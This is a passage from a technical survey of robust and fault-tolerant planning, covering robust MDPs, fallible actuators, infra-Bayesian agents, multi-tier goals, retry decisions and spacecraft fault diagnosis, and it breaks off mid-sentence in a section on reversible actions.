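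Abate and colleagues proved that an ORBE policy exists for every robust MDP whose uncertainty is independent between states. They showed that repeatedly replacing a policy with one that dominates it leads to a limit that no policy dominates, as it does for goals without probabilities. Any policy that dominates one with the best worst case must also have the best worst case, so if the starting policy has this property, its replacements do too. Sorting histories into winning, pending and losing does not work here, because that method requires that probabilities can take any value strictly between 0 and 1.

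Their algorithm narrows down the candidates in up to four steps and stops as soon as one policy is left:

1. Keep the policies with the best worst-case value.
2. Of these, keep the policies with the best value under the most favourable probabilities.
3. In each state, keep the actions whose value rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best.
4. Keep the actions whose value is rising most slowly as the probabilities reach the best case.

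The last step picks the policy whose value is rising most slowly at the end of the line, because among policies that end at the same value, that one must have been highest just before. If several policies remain after all four steps, any of them will do. When only one state's probabilities vary, a policy's value along the line from worst to best is one linear function divided by another, and two such functions with the same values and slopes at both ends are equal everywhere on the line. Away from the line, a policy that does better on one side must do worse on the other, so it cannot dominate. This last argument requires the line to pass through the interior of the uncertainty set, so the designer may have to shift its end point slightly.

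In the two-state example, step 2 is enough, since 6.2 is more than 4.5. Step 3 would also work, because the value of a₂ rises twice as fast as that of a₁ near ξ = 0.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on grids where a robot sometimes slips and stays where it is. For each direction the robot had two actions, one with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance could be the same or lower. Both had the same worst case, but only the second was best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, mostly kept whichever action came first in the model. It chose the best-effort action in 21–23% of states when the fixed action came first, and in 85–90% when the best-effort action came first. Running PRISM again for the most favourable probabilities raised this to 100% in every test. On grids with 10,000 states, the second run increased the time from about 49 to 54 seconds.

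In a separate implementation for a more general kind of uncertainty set, ordinary robust planning took 164 seconds on a grid of 900 states. Adding the best-case step raised the time to 274 seconds, while comparing slopes instead took 172 seconds. The grids were designed to have a tie in every state, so the tests do not measure how often ties occur in practice.

The method has no effect unless options tie in the worst case. It never accepts a slightly worse worst case to get a much better ordinary case. With p between 0.2 and 0.7, the ramp's worst expected time is 10 minutes and the lift's is 11, so only the ramp remains after step 1. The method ignores the fact that the lift takes 8.5 minutes at p = 0.45. If the range were 0.2 to 0.6, the two would tie at 10 minutes and the method would choose the lift, which is faster everywhere else in the range. If the upper limit were 0.61, the method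 would choose the ramp again because the lift's worst expected time would be 0.1 minutes longer.

Abate and colleagues leave policies with a nearly optimal worst case to future work. A designer could accept any policy whose worst case is within 1 minute of the best, which would keep the lift as a candidate when p ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. Dominance alone would still not decide between the lift and the ramp, because the lift is slower when p is above 0.6. The designer would need another criterion, such as the expected time at the best estimate of p.

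### Components that wear out with use

So far, the robot's choices have had no effect on whether the lift works. For a robot's own motors and wheels they often do, since each use may be the one that breaks them. Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators*, extended the MDP to cover this. (An actuator is a part that produces movement.)

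The state in their model has two parts, the robot's situation s and the set I of actuators that still work. Each action u has a reliability ρ(s, u), the probability that using it does not break its actuator. If the actuator survives, the robot moves according to the usual probabilities T. If it breaks, the robot moves according to a different set of probabilities F, and it can never use that actuator again. Write J for the set I without the broken actuator. The Bellman equation becomes

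V(s, I) = max over u of [ R(s, u) + γ × Σ ( ρ T V(s′, I) + (1 − ρ) F V(s′, J) ) ],

where ρ, T and F depend on the action and the sum is over the next situations s′. The second term makes the planner take into account what the robot will still be able to do after a failure.

An ordinary discount factor is already a crude version of this idea. Discounting rewards by 0.9 per step gives the same expected total as a 10% chance that the robot stops for good after each step. Baldes and colleagues replace that single, complete breakdown with separate failures that leave the robot partly able to work.

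In the main example, a robot has wheels, which are fast on roads, and tracks, which are slower but more reliable and can cross any ground. The shortest route crosses a bridge with a minimum speed that only the wheels can reach. A planner that ignores failures uses the wheels all the way. If they break just before the bridge, the robot must return to the start and take a different route across sand and grass. The optimal policy also heads for the bridge, but it switches to the tracks on the approach to save the wheels for the crossing. Near the destination it uses the wheels for speed, since the tracks can finish the trip if the wheels break.

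A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the wheels save 1 minute on each stretch of road and have a 2% chance of breaking there. If losing them near the bridge adds an hour to the trip, the average delay from using them there is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes, which is more than they save. If losing them near the start adds only 20 minutes, because the robot has less ground to retrace, the average delay is 0.4 minutes and using them is worthwhile. After the bridge, the delay from losing them drops again.

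With m actuators there are 2ᵐ possible sets of working ones, so a robot with 12 actuators on a 36-cell grid has 147,456 states. Baldes and colleagues reduced the work by solving the smallest sets first. This order works because broken actuators never recover, so the values for any set depend only on that set and its subsets. The subsets' values also make good starting guesses, because an extra working actuator never makes the robot worse off. A planner that treated all the states as one problem became impractical beyond 6 actuators, while the new planners reached 12. With the better starting guesses, 12 actuators took about as much work as 10 did without them.

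The model assumes that the robot detects every failure and that one actuator's failure does not directly cause another's. It also requires an exact reliability for every action. If the wheels' chance of breaking were 1.5% instead of 2%, the average delay from using them near the bridge would be 0.9 minutes, and the robot should no longer save them. A designer who knows only that the chance is between 1% and 2% must again plan with an uncertainty set.

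### Mixing averages with worst cases

Sometimes a designer can put a probability on one question but not on another. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the lift has a maintenance contract, in which case p is at most 0.2. Without a contract, p could be anything from 0.5 to 1. A robust planner that knows only that p lies between 0 and 1 calculates a worst expected time of 14 minutes and takes the ramp. A planner that finds the worst case with and without a contract, then weights each by its probability, gets 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 14 = 7.6 minutes and takes the lift.

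Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making developed in AI safety research, combines the two kinds of uncertainty in this way. Each hypothesis may be imprecise, meaning it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent can average over hypotheses for which it has probabilities, and it assumes the worst where it has none. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies how such agents learn. In the paper, a hypothesis gives a set of distributions for each action, and an adversarial environment chooses from that set. The paper measures regret against the best value that the agent could guarantee under the true hypothesis.

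Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this type. (Reinforcement learning, or RL, means learning from rewards.) The agent stores a finite list of evaluators, each consisting of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a fixed amount b. An evaluator scores a policy with reward f as

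λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

The agent values each policy at the lowest score any evaluator gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest value. After an observation, the agent takes the courses of events that did not happen and adds their expected reward to b, whereas a Bayesian agent discards them. A policy may do badly under different evaluators in different courses of events, so discarding some of them could change which evaluator gives the lowest score. The agent could then abandon a plan that was right at the outset.

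In the first test of caution, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The comparison agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose arm 1. This is weak evidence against ordinary Bayesian planning because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that considered all the permitted combinations equally likely would also choose arm 2.

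The second test is more informative. One arm paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm was also a trap that occasionally cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probability on the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent started with a fixed estimate. The table gives regret in units of expected reward:

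| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right estimate, and far better than one with a badly wrong estimate. Random exploration hardly helped the agent with the wrong estimate, which had a median regret of 595.2. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution increased its regret. Each choice of the weaker arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices, and it almost never used the better arm.

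Taking the medians as typical, the infra-Bayesian agent saves 600 compared with a Bayesian agent whose estimate of 1% is badly wrong, and loses about 39 compared with one whose estimate is right. A designer should therefore prefer the infra-Bayesian agent if the chance of such an error is above roughly 6%. The threshold would be higher with a less extreme error or a milder trap.

The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems without states, where each choice leaves the next one unchanged. It could choose between the lift and the ramp, but it could not plan a trip in which the robot walks to the lift, looks at it and then decides. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number of choices it makes, so its average loss per choice doesn't fall to zero with experience.

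Real traps can be worse than the one in this test, where the agent could carry on after losing 1,000. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a first move that leads either to the smallest possible loss forever or to the largest, and nothing indicates which. No policy can do well in both cases, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do. A robot faces the same problem if it can only find out whether a lift is safe by riding in it, and the lift might trap it permanently.

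## Preparing lesser goals for when assumptions fail

When something happens that a planning model rules out, an agent usually replans with the same model. Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020) question this practice in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)*, because the model has just proved wrong. They propose multi-tier planning, in which the designer supplies several models, ranked by how much they assume, and a goal for each. The agent starts with the most ambitious goal. When an assumption fails, it switches to a model that assumes less and pursues that model's goal.

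### The corridor robot

In their example, a robot stands at its base at one end of a corridor three cells long. It can walk one cell at a time or run to the far end in a single action. The designer doesn't know the exact shape of the corridor or how reliable the robot's motors are, so there are three models:

| Tier | Walking | Running | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Always works | Always works | Reach the far end undamaged |
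| Middle | Always works, but may scratch the robot | Always works, but may scratch the robot | Reach the far end, scratched or not |
| Lowest | May also scratch the robot without moving it | May also break the robot | Be at the base, not broken, for servicing |

All three models have the same actions and the same conditions for using them, and differ only in the actions' possible outcomes. Each model allows every outcome that the model above it allows, and more.

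The agent uses the tiers as follows:

1. Start with the top model and follow its policy.
2. After each action, check whether the current model permits what happened.
3. If it does, carry on.
4. If not, switch to the highest model that does permit it, and follow that model's policy from the current state.

If the robot walks one cell and gets scratched, it drops to the middle tier and continues to the far end. If it tries to walk and doesn't move, it drops to the lowest tier and heads for the base.

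### Where each lower policy must work

A lower policy never has to work from the original starting state, unless the agent happens to be there when it drops. It has to work from the states in which the agent might start to use it, which Ciolek and colleagues call triggering states:

- For the top model, the only triggering state is the starting state.
- For any other model D, take each higher model's policy and follow it from that model's triggering states. If an action can have an outcome that D permits and no model above D permits, the resulting state is a triggering state for D.

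A set of policies solves the problem if, for every model D, the policy for D reaches D's goal from all of D's triggering states, provided that D is correct from then on.

Suppose the top policy is to walk. The robot can then enter the middle tier scratched, either halfway along the corridor or at the far end, and it can achieve the middle goal from both places. It can also enter the lowest tier scratched, either at the base or halfway along. If it is at the base, it has already achieved the lowest goal. If it is halfway along, it follows a strong-cyclic policy: it walks back to the base, retrying if it doesn't move.

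Suppose the top policy is to run. Then one of the states that trigger the lowest tier is a broken robot, from which no policy can achieve any of the three goals. So the top policy must make the robot walk even when nothing goes wrong, although running always works under the top model and takes one action instead of two.

Keeping the lesser goals achievable therefore limits what the agent may do to pursue the highest one. In this example, the robot is cautious only because of the lowest tier. If the designer deleted that tier, the worst result of running would be a scratch, and the robot could run.

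### The lift with two deadlines

The delivery robot can have two tiers as well. In the top model the lift works, and the goal is delivery within 9 minutes. In the lower model the lift may be broken, and the goal is delivery within 15 minutes.

The top policy has to use the lift, because the ramp is too slow for the first deadline. If the robot tries the lift and finds it broken, it can still take the ramp and meet the second deadline with a minute to spare.

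With a second deadline of 13 minutes, the robot would reach the broken lift with 11 minutes left and need 12. The two tiers would have no solution, even though the ramp meets the 13-minute deadline easily. The definition requires a policy that achieves the 9-minute goal whenever the top model is correct, and that policy puts the second goal at risk. The designer would have to give up one of the deadlines.

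The same thing happens if a faulty lift can trap the robot between floors. If the lower model permits this, one of its triggering states is inside a stuck lift, and no policy delivers the parcel from there in time. The designer can drop the 9-minute goal, in which case the robot takes the ramp and is certain to meet the second deadline. Or the designer can move the trap to a third, lower model with a more modest goal, such as calling an engineer. The robot may then try the lift after all, since it can make the call from inside. The tier in which the designer lists a failure thus determines which goals the agent may risk losing to that failure.

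### One problem with fair and unfair outcomes

A planner could solve each tier separately and then check whether the policies connect, but it might have to repeat this many times. Ciolek and colleagues instead translate all the tiers into one nondeterministic planning problem. The state in that problem also records the current tier, and each action happens in up to three stages:

1. The agent takes the action in its current tier. The possible outcomes are the ones that this tier's model lists, plus a special outcome that means "anything may happen".
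2. After the special outcome, the planner applies a second version of the action, which has the outcomes from every tier.
3. The planner finds the highest model that permits the result. If that is the current model or one above it, the agent stays in its tier. Otherwise it drops.

The run ends when the agent achieves the goal of its current tier. The translation is compact, since the number of extra facts grows linearly with the number of models and the number of extra actions grows quadratically.

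The planner treats the outcomes in the first stage as fair and those in the second as unfair, so the agent must be ready for a failure but cannot count on one. If every outcome were fair, the robot could walk back and forth near its base until a walk failed, then drop to the lowest tier, where standing at the base counts as success. Treating failures as unfair rules out such plans.

The third stage compares results rather than causes, which can make a problem unsolvable. Suppose the robot is already scratched when it sets out, so it can't achieve the top goal of arriving undamaged. A new scratch leaves it as scratched as before, so as long as it keeps moving, it never observes anything that contradicts the top model. It therefore never drops to the middle tier, whose goal it could achieve, and the problem has no solution. When Ciolek and colleagues removed "undamaged" from the top goal, the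 problem became solvable again. A designer should check that each goal is achievable whenever its model is correct. For the delivery robot, a top deadline of 3 minutes would make the problem unsolvable, because the trip takes 4 minutes with a working lift.

Ciolek and colleagues tested only the corridor robot and the scratched variant. They used FOND-SAT, the only available planner they knew of that could handle fair and unfair actions together. It took about 600 seconds to find a 29-state controller for the original version, which is a long time for a corridor of three cells. In preliminary tests, telling the planner that the agent never moves back up a tier made it about 30% faster. They present the result as a proof of feasibility and a baseline for better planners.

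### Stacks of controllers

The idea came from software engineering. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) describes a warehouse where robots store products and collect them for orders. The top goal is to keep delivering complete orders, which requires every product to be in stock eventually and every storage slot to work. The next goal is to deliver orders with at least one product in stock, which requires one working slot. The lowest goal is to move new supplies into storage, which requires only that the robots travel reliably between the supply area and the slots.

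The method builds the controllers from the bottom up, and each controller may do only what the controller below it would also allow, so if the top controller has to stop, everything it has done so far is consistent with the lower goals. This restriction is needed even when the higher goal implies the lower one, because two controllers might pursue the same lower goal in incompatible ways.

This rule is stricter than the one based on triggering states. Ciolek and colleagues point out that it would exclude their corridor robot, whose lowest policy returns to the base while its highest policy walks away from it. The rule can also miss solutions when a lower goal is to make something happen. There may be no single controller that allows every way of achieving that goal, and the planner then has to commit to one way, which may block the higher goal. This problem doesn't arise when the lower goal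 is to avoid something, because a single controller can leave every safe course of action open to the tier above.

D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments*, applied the method to a robot that patrols five regions and collects rewards:

| Tier | Assumption | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each region always gives the same reward | Keep collecting the main reward and at least one other |
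| 3 | The main reward fails to appear at most five times in a row | Collect the main reward within seven actions |
| 2 | The robot always arrives where it meant to go | Keep collecting the main reward, with no time limit |
| 1 | The robot may arrive in a neighbouring region | Avoid serious damage |

The software built a combined controller with 2,427 states in just under 3 seconds. The corridor controller was far smaller and took 200 times as long, but the two studies used different kinds of planner, so the difference in time is weak evidence of which formulation is harder.

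One run shows all four tiers failing in turn. The robot visits the region with the main reward and receives a different reward, which ends tier 4. Repeated wrong rewards then exceed the limit in tier 3. The robot next sets off for region 1 but arrives in region 3, which ends tier 2. Finally, it suffers serious damage in a region where even the lowest model ruled out such damage, which ends tier 1. A controller with only the top model would have failed at the first wrong reward.

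As with the corridor robot, the lowest tier restricts the others. The robot must never set off for region 3, because it might slip into region 4 and be damaged. Since each controller stays within the limits of the one below, this ban applies even in tier 4, whose model rules out slipping.

The team also tried a similar stack on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with coloured balls as rewards. When they deliberately exceeded the top tier's limit on damage, the robot switched to the lower tier's goal and sought repair.

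### Several goals under one model

A designer may trust a single model but still want to rank several goals. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, study lists of goals in temporal logic in which achieving any goal also achieves all the easier ones. (LTLf is a temporal logic for tasks that end.) They look for an adaptive strategy, which at every moment

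- guarantees the hardest goal that the agent can guarantee, and
- without giving up that guarantee, keeps the hardest possible further goal open in case events turn out well.

If a harder goal becomes certain along the way, the strategy guarantees that one from then on.

In their example, a robot cleaning a circular building must clean Office D and should preferably clean Lab II as well, ideally before the office. The way to the lab passes through security gates, which the building manager may close at any time, so a robot that went to the lab first could get locked in and never reach the office. Under the adaptive strategy, the robot therefore gives up the ideal order. It goes to Office D through the other offices, cleans it, and then cleans the lab if the gates are still open.

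A best-effort policy for just one of these goals might not do this. If the robot's only goal were to clean Office D, it could stop once the office was clean. If its only goal were to clean both rooms, it could start with the lab and risk failing at both.

Suppose the delivery robot has two goals, a 15-minute deadline and a harder 9-minute one. It tries the lift, which guarantees the 15-minute deadline and keeps the 9-minute one possible. If the lift might trap it, the robot gives up on 9 minutes and follows a policy that is sure to meet the 15-minute deadline, such as taking the ramp. Separate models with these two goals had no solution in that case, but an adaptive strategy always exists because it gives up a harder goal whenever pursuing that goal would endanger an easier one.

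To compute the strategy, the planner first finds, for each goal, the states from which the agent can guarantee it and the states from which it is at least possible. It then takes each pair of goals and finds the states from which the agent can guarantee the easier goal while keeping the harder one possible. This search works backwards from the states in which the agent has achieved both. It adds a state if some action there has

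- at least one outcome that leads towards both goals, and
- no outcome that puts the easier goal at risk.

While running, the robot looks up its current state in these results. It finds the hardest goal it can guarantee, then the hardest further goal it can keep possible, and takes the action stored for that pair. If it can't guarantee any goal, it acts to keep open the hardest goal that is still possible.

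Because the goals form a single ranking, n goals give n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. For 10 goals, that is 45 pairs rather than 1,024 combinations. The complexity is otherwise the same as for a single best-effort goal. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove these results but report no experiments. The nearest tests are for the reverse problem, with one goal and several models. In *Effective Approach to LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Multi-Tier Environments*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues describe a robot delivering packages in a building where a child has keys to some of the doors. The designer doesn't know which keys, so each model gives the child more of them than the last. At every step, the robot follows the policy for the model with the most keys in which it can still guarantee delivery. If no model allows that guarantee, it uses the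 model with the fewest keys in which delivery is still possible. The resulting policy is best-effort in every model.

Aminof and colleagues keep the models separate and compare them only while the robot is running, so the work grows in proportion to the number of models. If they combined the models into one automaton, its size would grow exponentially with that number. They tested their method on a game in which the environment asks to increase a binary counter, the agent grants or refuses each request, and the goal is to set every bit to 1. With a limit of 300 seconds on a laptop, their program handled 8-bit counters with up to 76 models. It solved none of the games with 9 or 10 bits, because converting the goal into an automaton took too long.

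These tests measure speed but not how well the method resolves conflicts between models, since granting every request is a best-effort policy in every test. The goal also stays the same in every model. Both papers leave pairing each weaker model with a weaker goal to future work.

### What the designer has to supply

Multi-tier planning needs a ranked set of models, a goal for each, and sensors that can reveal when a model is wrong. Choosing the models is the hardest part. Each extra tier protects against more failures, but it may also rule out useful actions in the tiers above, as the corridor robot's lowest tier rules out running.

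The designer must also decide how much evidence should make the agent drop to a lower tier, since one missed call does not prove that a lift is broken. Ciolek and colleagues suggest combining tiers with a fault budget, so that the agent changes tier only after a certain number of failures.

Some models can be left unranked against each other, but this causes problems. Suppose the lift isn't working. In one model, its motor has failed and the ramp is open. In another, a power cut has stopped the lift and locked the door to the ramp. Both models fit what the robot has seen and neither ranks above the other, so the robot has to guess. If it chooses the motor-failure model and then finds the door locked, it cannot switch to the power-cut model. It has to drop to a model ranked below both and pursue that model's lesser goal.

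Some goals don't have to be prepared in advance. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, studies agents that receive a new goal partway through a task and must find a strategy that achieves both the new goal and the original one.

### When no tier fits

The warehouse method handles failures that even the lowest model rules out by adding a tier 0, in which anything can happen, any action is allowed and the goal is always true. The agent can therefore keep running, but with no guarantee about what it will achieve. If the designer wants it to do something in particular at that point, such as stop, the designer has to specify that separately.

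The agent may also fail to notice that its model is wrong. D'Ippolito and colleagues describe a robot that carries objects from the east end of a room to the west end but cannot sense its own position. It starts in the west and tries to move east twice, but its wheels slip and it stays where it is. Nothing contradicts the top model until the robot tries to pick up an object that isn't there. By then it has taken three actions on a false assumption. If a failure never produced a contradiction, the robot would stay in the top tier indefinitely.

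### Climbing back up

Ciolek and colleagues' agent can move down a tier but not back up, even if somebody repairs the fault. An adaptive strategy does return to harder goals when they become achievable, but only if its single model already includes the events that make them achievable.

The software engineering method can restore a higher tier by planning again. The agent stopped tracking the higher model when it dropped to a lower tier, so it may not know which of that model's states it is in. The planner therefore lists the states consistent with the tier below and looks for a controller that works from all of them. For the robot that lost its position, the new controller can start by trying to put an object down. This works only at the west end, so the robot learns from the result whether it is there. The guarantee for the restored tier applies only from that moment on. The method doesn't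 specify when to try restoring a tier, but D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest using a timer or knowledge of the particular task.

Returning to the higher goal can put the lower one at risk. Suppose the delivery robot has found the lift broken and is back at its starting point after 4 minutes, when it receives a message that the lift is working again. A second trip to the lift would get the parcel upstairs after 8 minutes in total, in time for the first deadline. But if the message is wrong, the robot will be at a broken lift after 6 minutes, with only 9 minutes left before the second deadline and a ramp route that takes 12. The warehouse method would not allow the second trip while the lower model still permits a broken lift, because the restored controller must also stay within the limits of the one below. To use the repaired lift, the robot would need evidence reliable enough for the designer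 to rule out a second breakdown.

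## Testing the suspect component and checking before irreversible steps

Each unanswered call makes it more likely that a lift is broken. An agent has to decide how many failures to accept before changing its plan. Language-model agents face the same decision when a software tool keeps returning errors.

### When to stop retrying

Suppose the lift is permanently broken with probability 0.1. A broken lift misses every call, and a working one misses a call with probability 0.2. After n missed calls in a row, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the lift is broken as

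0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ).

This is about 36% after one missed call, 74% after two and 93% after three.

Whether to call again also depends on what a missed call costs and what a successful one saves. As before, a missed call costs the robot 1 minute. From the lift, the ride takes 2 minutes and the way back and up the ramp takes 12, so a successful call saves 10. If s is the chance that the next call works, another call is worthwhile when

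10 × s > 1 × (1 − s).

| Missed calls so far | Chance that the lift is broken | Chance that the next call works | Average saving | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 51% | 5.1 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 2 | 74% | 21% | 2.1 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 3 | 93% | 5% | 0.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

The robot should call up to three times and then leave for the ramp. Every missed call lowers s, so once a call is not worth making, no later one will be. The robot therefore only has to look one call ahead.

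In general, if a failed attempt loses c and a successful one saves G, the agent should try again while s is above c / (c + G). For the lift, this threshold is 1/11. If each missed call took 5 minutes, the threshold would be 1/3 and the robot should leave after two missed calls. The same is true if a missed call takes 1 minute but the ramp route is only 2 minutes slower than the ride. A deadline can end the retries sooner. With 15 minutes for the delivery, the robot has exactly 12 left after its first missed call, so it must leave at once to be sure of arriving in time.

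The calculation assumes that a working lift's missed calls are independent. If somebody upstairs holds the doors open for several minutes, a working lift will miss every call in that time. Three quick calls are then no more informative than one, and the chance that the lift is broken stays at 36%. Waiting a few minutes before the next call would give better evidence.

*Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) applies the same reasoning to computer hardware, where transient faults are, by published estimates, 4 to 1,000 times as frequent as permanent ones. Its method also allows for parts that break between tests, faulty parts that sometimes pass a test, and false alarms. In one example, a processor repeats a task 20 times a second and transient faults are ten times as frequent as permanent ones. A single failure after a long run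 of successes raises the chance of a permanent fault to 25%, or to 10% if the test gives a false alarm once in a billion runs. A second failure in a row makes a permanent fault almost certain, because two separate transient faults are very unlikely within a twentieth of a second. It takes more failures to be as certain that the lift is broken, because even a working lift misses one call in five.

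Successes count as evidence too. In the version of this example without false alarms, the chance of a permanent fault falls if successes outnumber failures by more than about 17 to 1, and otherwise rises towards certainty. The chance never reaches zero, because the part may have broken after the last test.

Pizza and colleagues keep this probability separate from the decision about what to do. The operator should discard a part if keeping it has a higher expected loss than discarding it. Airlines often replace modules that later turn out to be sound, which is expensive. On a spacecraft, the same mistake may use up the spares, but keeping a broken part may lose the whole system. The same 25% probability could therefore justify a replacement when five spares are left but not when only one is.

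Lin and Shin (1994), in *An Optimal Retry Policy Based on Fault Classification*, add a third type of fault, the intermittent fault, which comes and goes. Their method sets the retry time to minimise the expected time to finish the current task, and updates its estimates of the fault rates after each retry. For an intermittent fault, they suggest that the computer retry each time the fault returns, if that is the quicker way to finish the task, and then take the part out of service for repair.

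### Working out which part has failed

Calling the lift again tests only whether it works as a whole, but other signs may show why it isn't coming. Suppose the lamp beside the lift is dark. If the motor and the lamp each burn out with probability 0.01, independently of each other, both have failed with probability 0.0001. A power cut, with probability 0.001, would explain both failures and is ten times as likely. If the lamp is lit, there is no power cut, and the motor becomes the most likely cause. The robot's next step depends on the cause, because a power cut may also have locked the door to the ramp.

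Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, describe a program called Livingstone that reasons like this about spacecraft. Its model lists the modes each component can be in, such as on, off or failed, what the component does in each mode, and how likely it is to move from one mode to another. After each command, Livingstone

1. works out which combinations of modes the spacecraft could now be in,
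2. discards the combinations that contradict the sensor readings,
3. ranks the rest by probability, and
4. if something has failed, looks for the cheapest set of commands that restores the desired function.

A model with 80 components and an average of 3.5 modes each can have around 10⁴³ combinations of modes, too many to check individually. When a combination contradicts the sensor readings, Livingstone identifies the few modes responsible and skips every other combination that contains them. On seven simulated failures during an approach to Saturn, it checked between 4 and 16 combinations per failure and took at most 5.5 seconds. It usually ended with two likely explanations instead of one because spacecraft carry few sensors to save weight.

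Williams and Nayak illustrate the choice of commands with a spacecraft that has two main engines. Ordinary valves leading to the left engine can open and close repeatedly. The route to the right engine also passes through pyro valves, which a small explosive charge can switch only once. As long as the left engine works, the program should use it to produce thrust, because doing so doesn't require firing any pyro valves. If the left engine overheats, the program should fire only the two pyro valves that the right engine needs.

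This scheme penalizes irreversible steps more than reversible ones. Burton, the planner in Williams and Nayak's *A Reactive Planner for a Model-Based Executive*, is stricter and takes irreversible, potentially damaging steps only to make repairs.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, Livingstone flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 as part of Remote Agent, a program that controlled the spacecraft from on board. Ground controllers gave Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, instead of timed commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and a component called the executive carried it out while Livingstone tracked the state of the hardware.

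*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes two levels of response to a fault. If the fault is minor, Livingstone finds a repair or workaround and the plan continues. If it is serious, the executive abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft into a safe configuration and requests a new plan from the planner.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how engineers tested Remote Agent with simulated faults. In one test, the camera's power switch was stuck on. Remote Agent could not turn the camera off as planned, so it made a new plan that left the camera on. The team also prepared scenarios for a communication failure on the data bus and for a thruster valve stuck closed.

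On the second morning of the first run, a real fault kept Remote Agent from shutting down the ion engine on schedule. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. The fault depended on a small difference in timing and had not occurred once in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Engineers stopped the run with about 70% of the test objectives met and completed the rest in a six-hour run later that week. Livingstone could not have diagnosed the fault because its model described the spacecraft and not the executive's code.

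The version that flew also kept only one explanation at a time. According to Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, its successor Livingstone2 tracks several and can revise an earlier diagnosis when new observations arrive. This is useful in cases like the lift. After the first missed call, the lift is still more likely to be working (64%) than broken (36%). An agent that kept only the more likely explanation would have ruled out a broken lift, which becomes the more likely explanation after the second missed call.

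### Planning with what still works

To use a diagnosis, a planner needs information about which actions the broken part rules out. *Combining Runtime Diagnosis and AI-Planning in a Mobile Autonomous Robot* (Weber and Wotawa, 2010) describes how to derive this information for a soccer-playing robot whose software components sometimes crash. The robot restarts a crashed component and removes it for good if it fails again. Simple rules then determine which capabilities the robot still has. For example, a robot that has data on where things are and can command its wheels can control its movement, and if it also has data on obstacles, it can avoid them. Each action lists the capabilities it needs, so an ordinary planner can leave out the actions that are no longer possible.

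Weber and Wotawa tested this on a simulated robot by making three components fail one after another:

| Component lost | Capability lost | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Avoiding obstacles | Try to score, but move slowly |
| Kicker | Kicking the ball | Block the path from the ball to the robot's own goal |
| Sensor fusion | Knowing where things are | None |

The robot could respond to the first failure only because its designers had added slow versions of its actions, which are safe enough without obstacle avoidance. With the original actions alone, losing the sonar would have stopped it.

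A robot may also be able to carry out an action but not tell whether it succeeded. Without its infrared ball detector, the soccer robot can move to the ball and grab it but can't confirm that it has the ball. Weber and Wotawa work backwards from the goal and require working sensors only for the conditions that the goal or a later step relies on. They first considered requiring a working sensor for every effect of every action, but this is too strict. Driving anywhere has the side effect of losing the ball, so a robot with a broken ball detector could not plan to drive at all.

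The method is of limited use when most components are essential, as six of the nine in the example were. It also requires the diagnosis to include the component that failed.

### Different rules for reversible and irreversible actions

An agent that discovers a failure after acting can replan if the action did no lasting harm. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), around this condition. AKR is designed for a robot whose plans come from a source that nobody can verify in advance, such as a language model.

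They define irreversibility relative to what the robot can do. Write Reach(s′) for the states that the robot can get to from state s′ using reversible actions that work as intended. An action is irreversible if, whenever it changes an allowed starting state s into another state s′,

s ∉ Reach(s′).

A damaged connector that a human crew could replace still counts as irreversible damage if the robot has no way to replace it.

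The robot labels every fact about its surroundings as true, false or undecided. Only trusted initial knowledge and measurements can settle whether a fact is true or false. The inventory record and the planner's statements count only as suggestions, since either may be wrong. After an action, the robot's sensors can confirm an effect, refute it or leave it undecided, for instance because the camera could not capture the result.

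Before the robot carries out an action that the planner proposes, AKR applies one of two tests:

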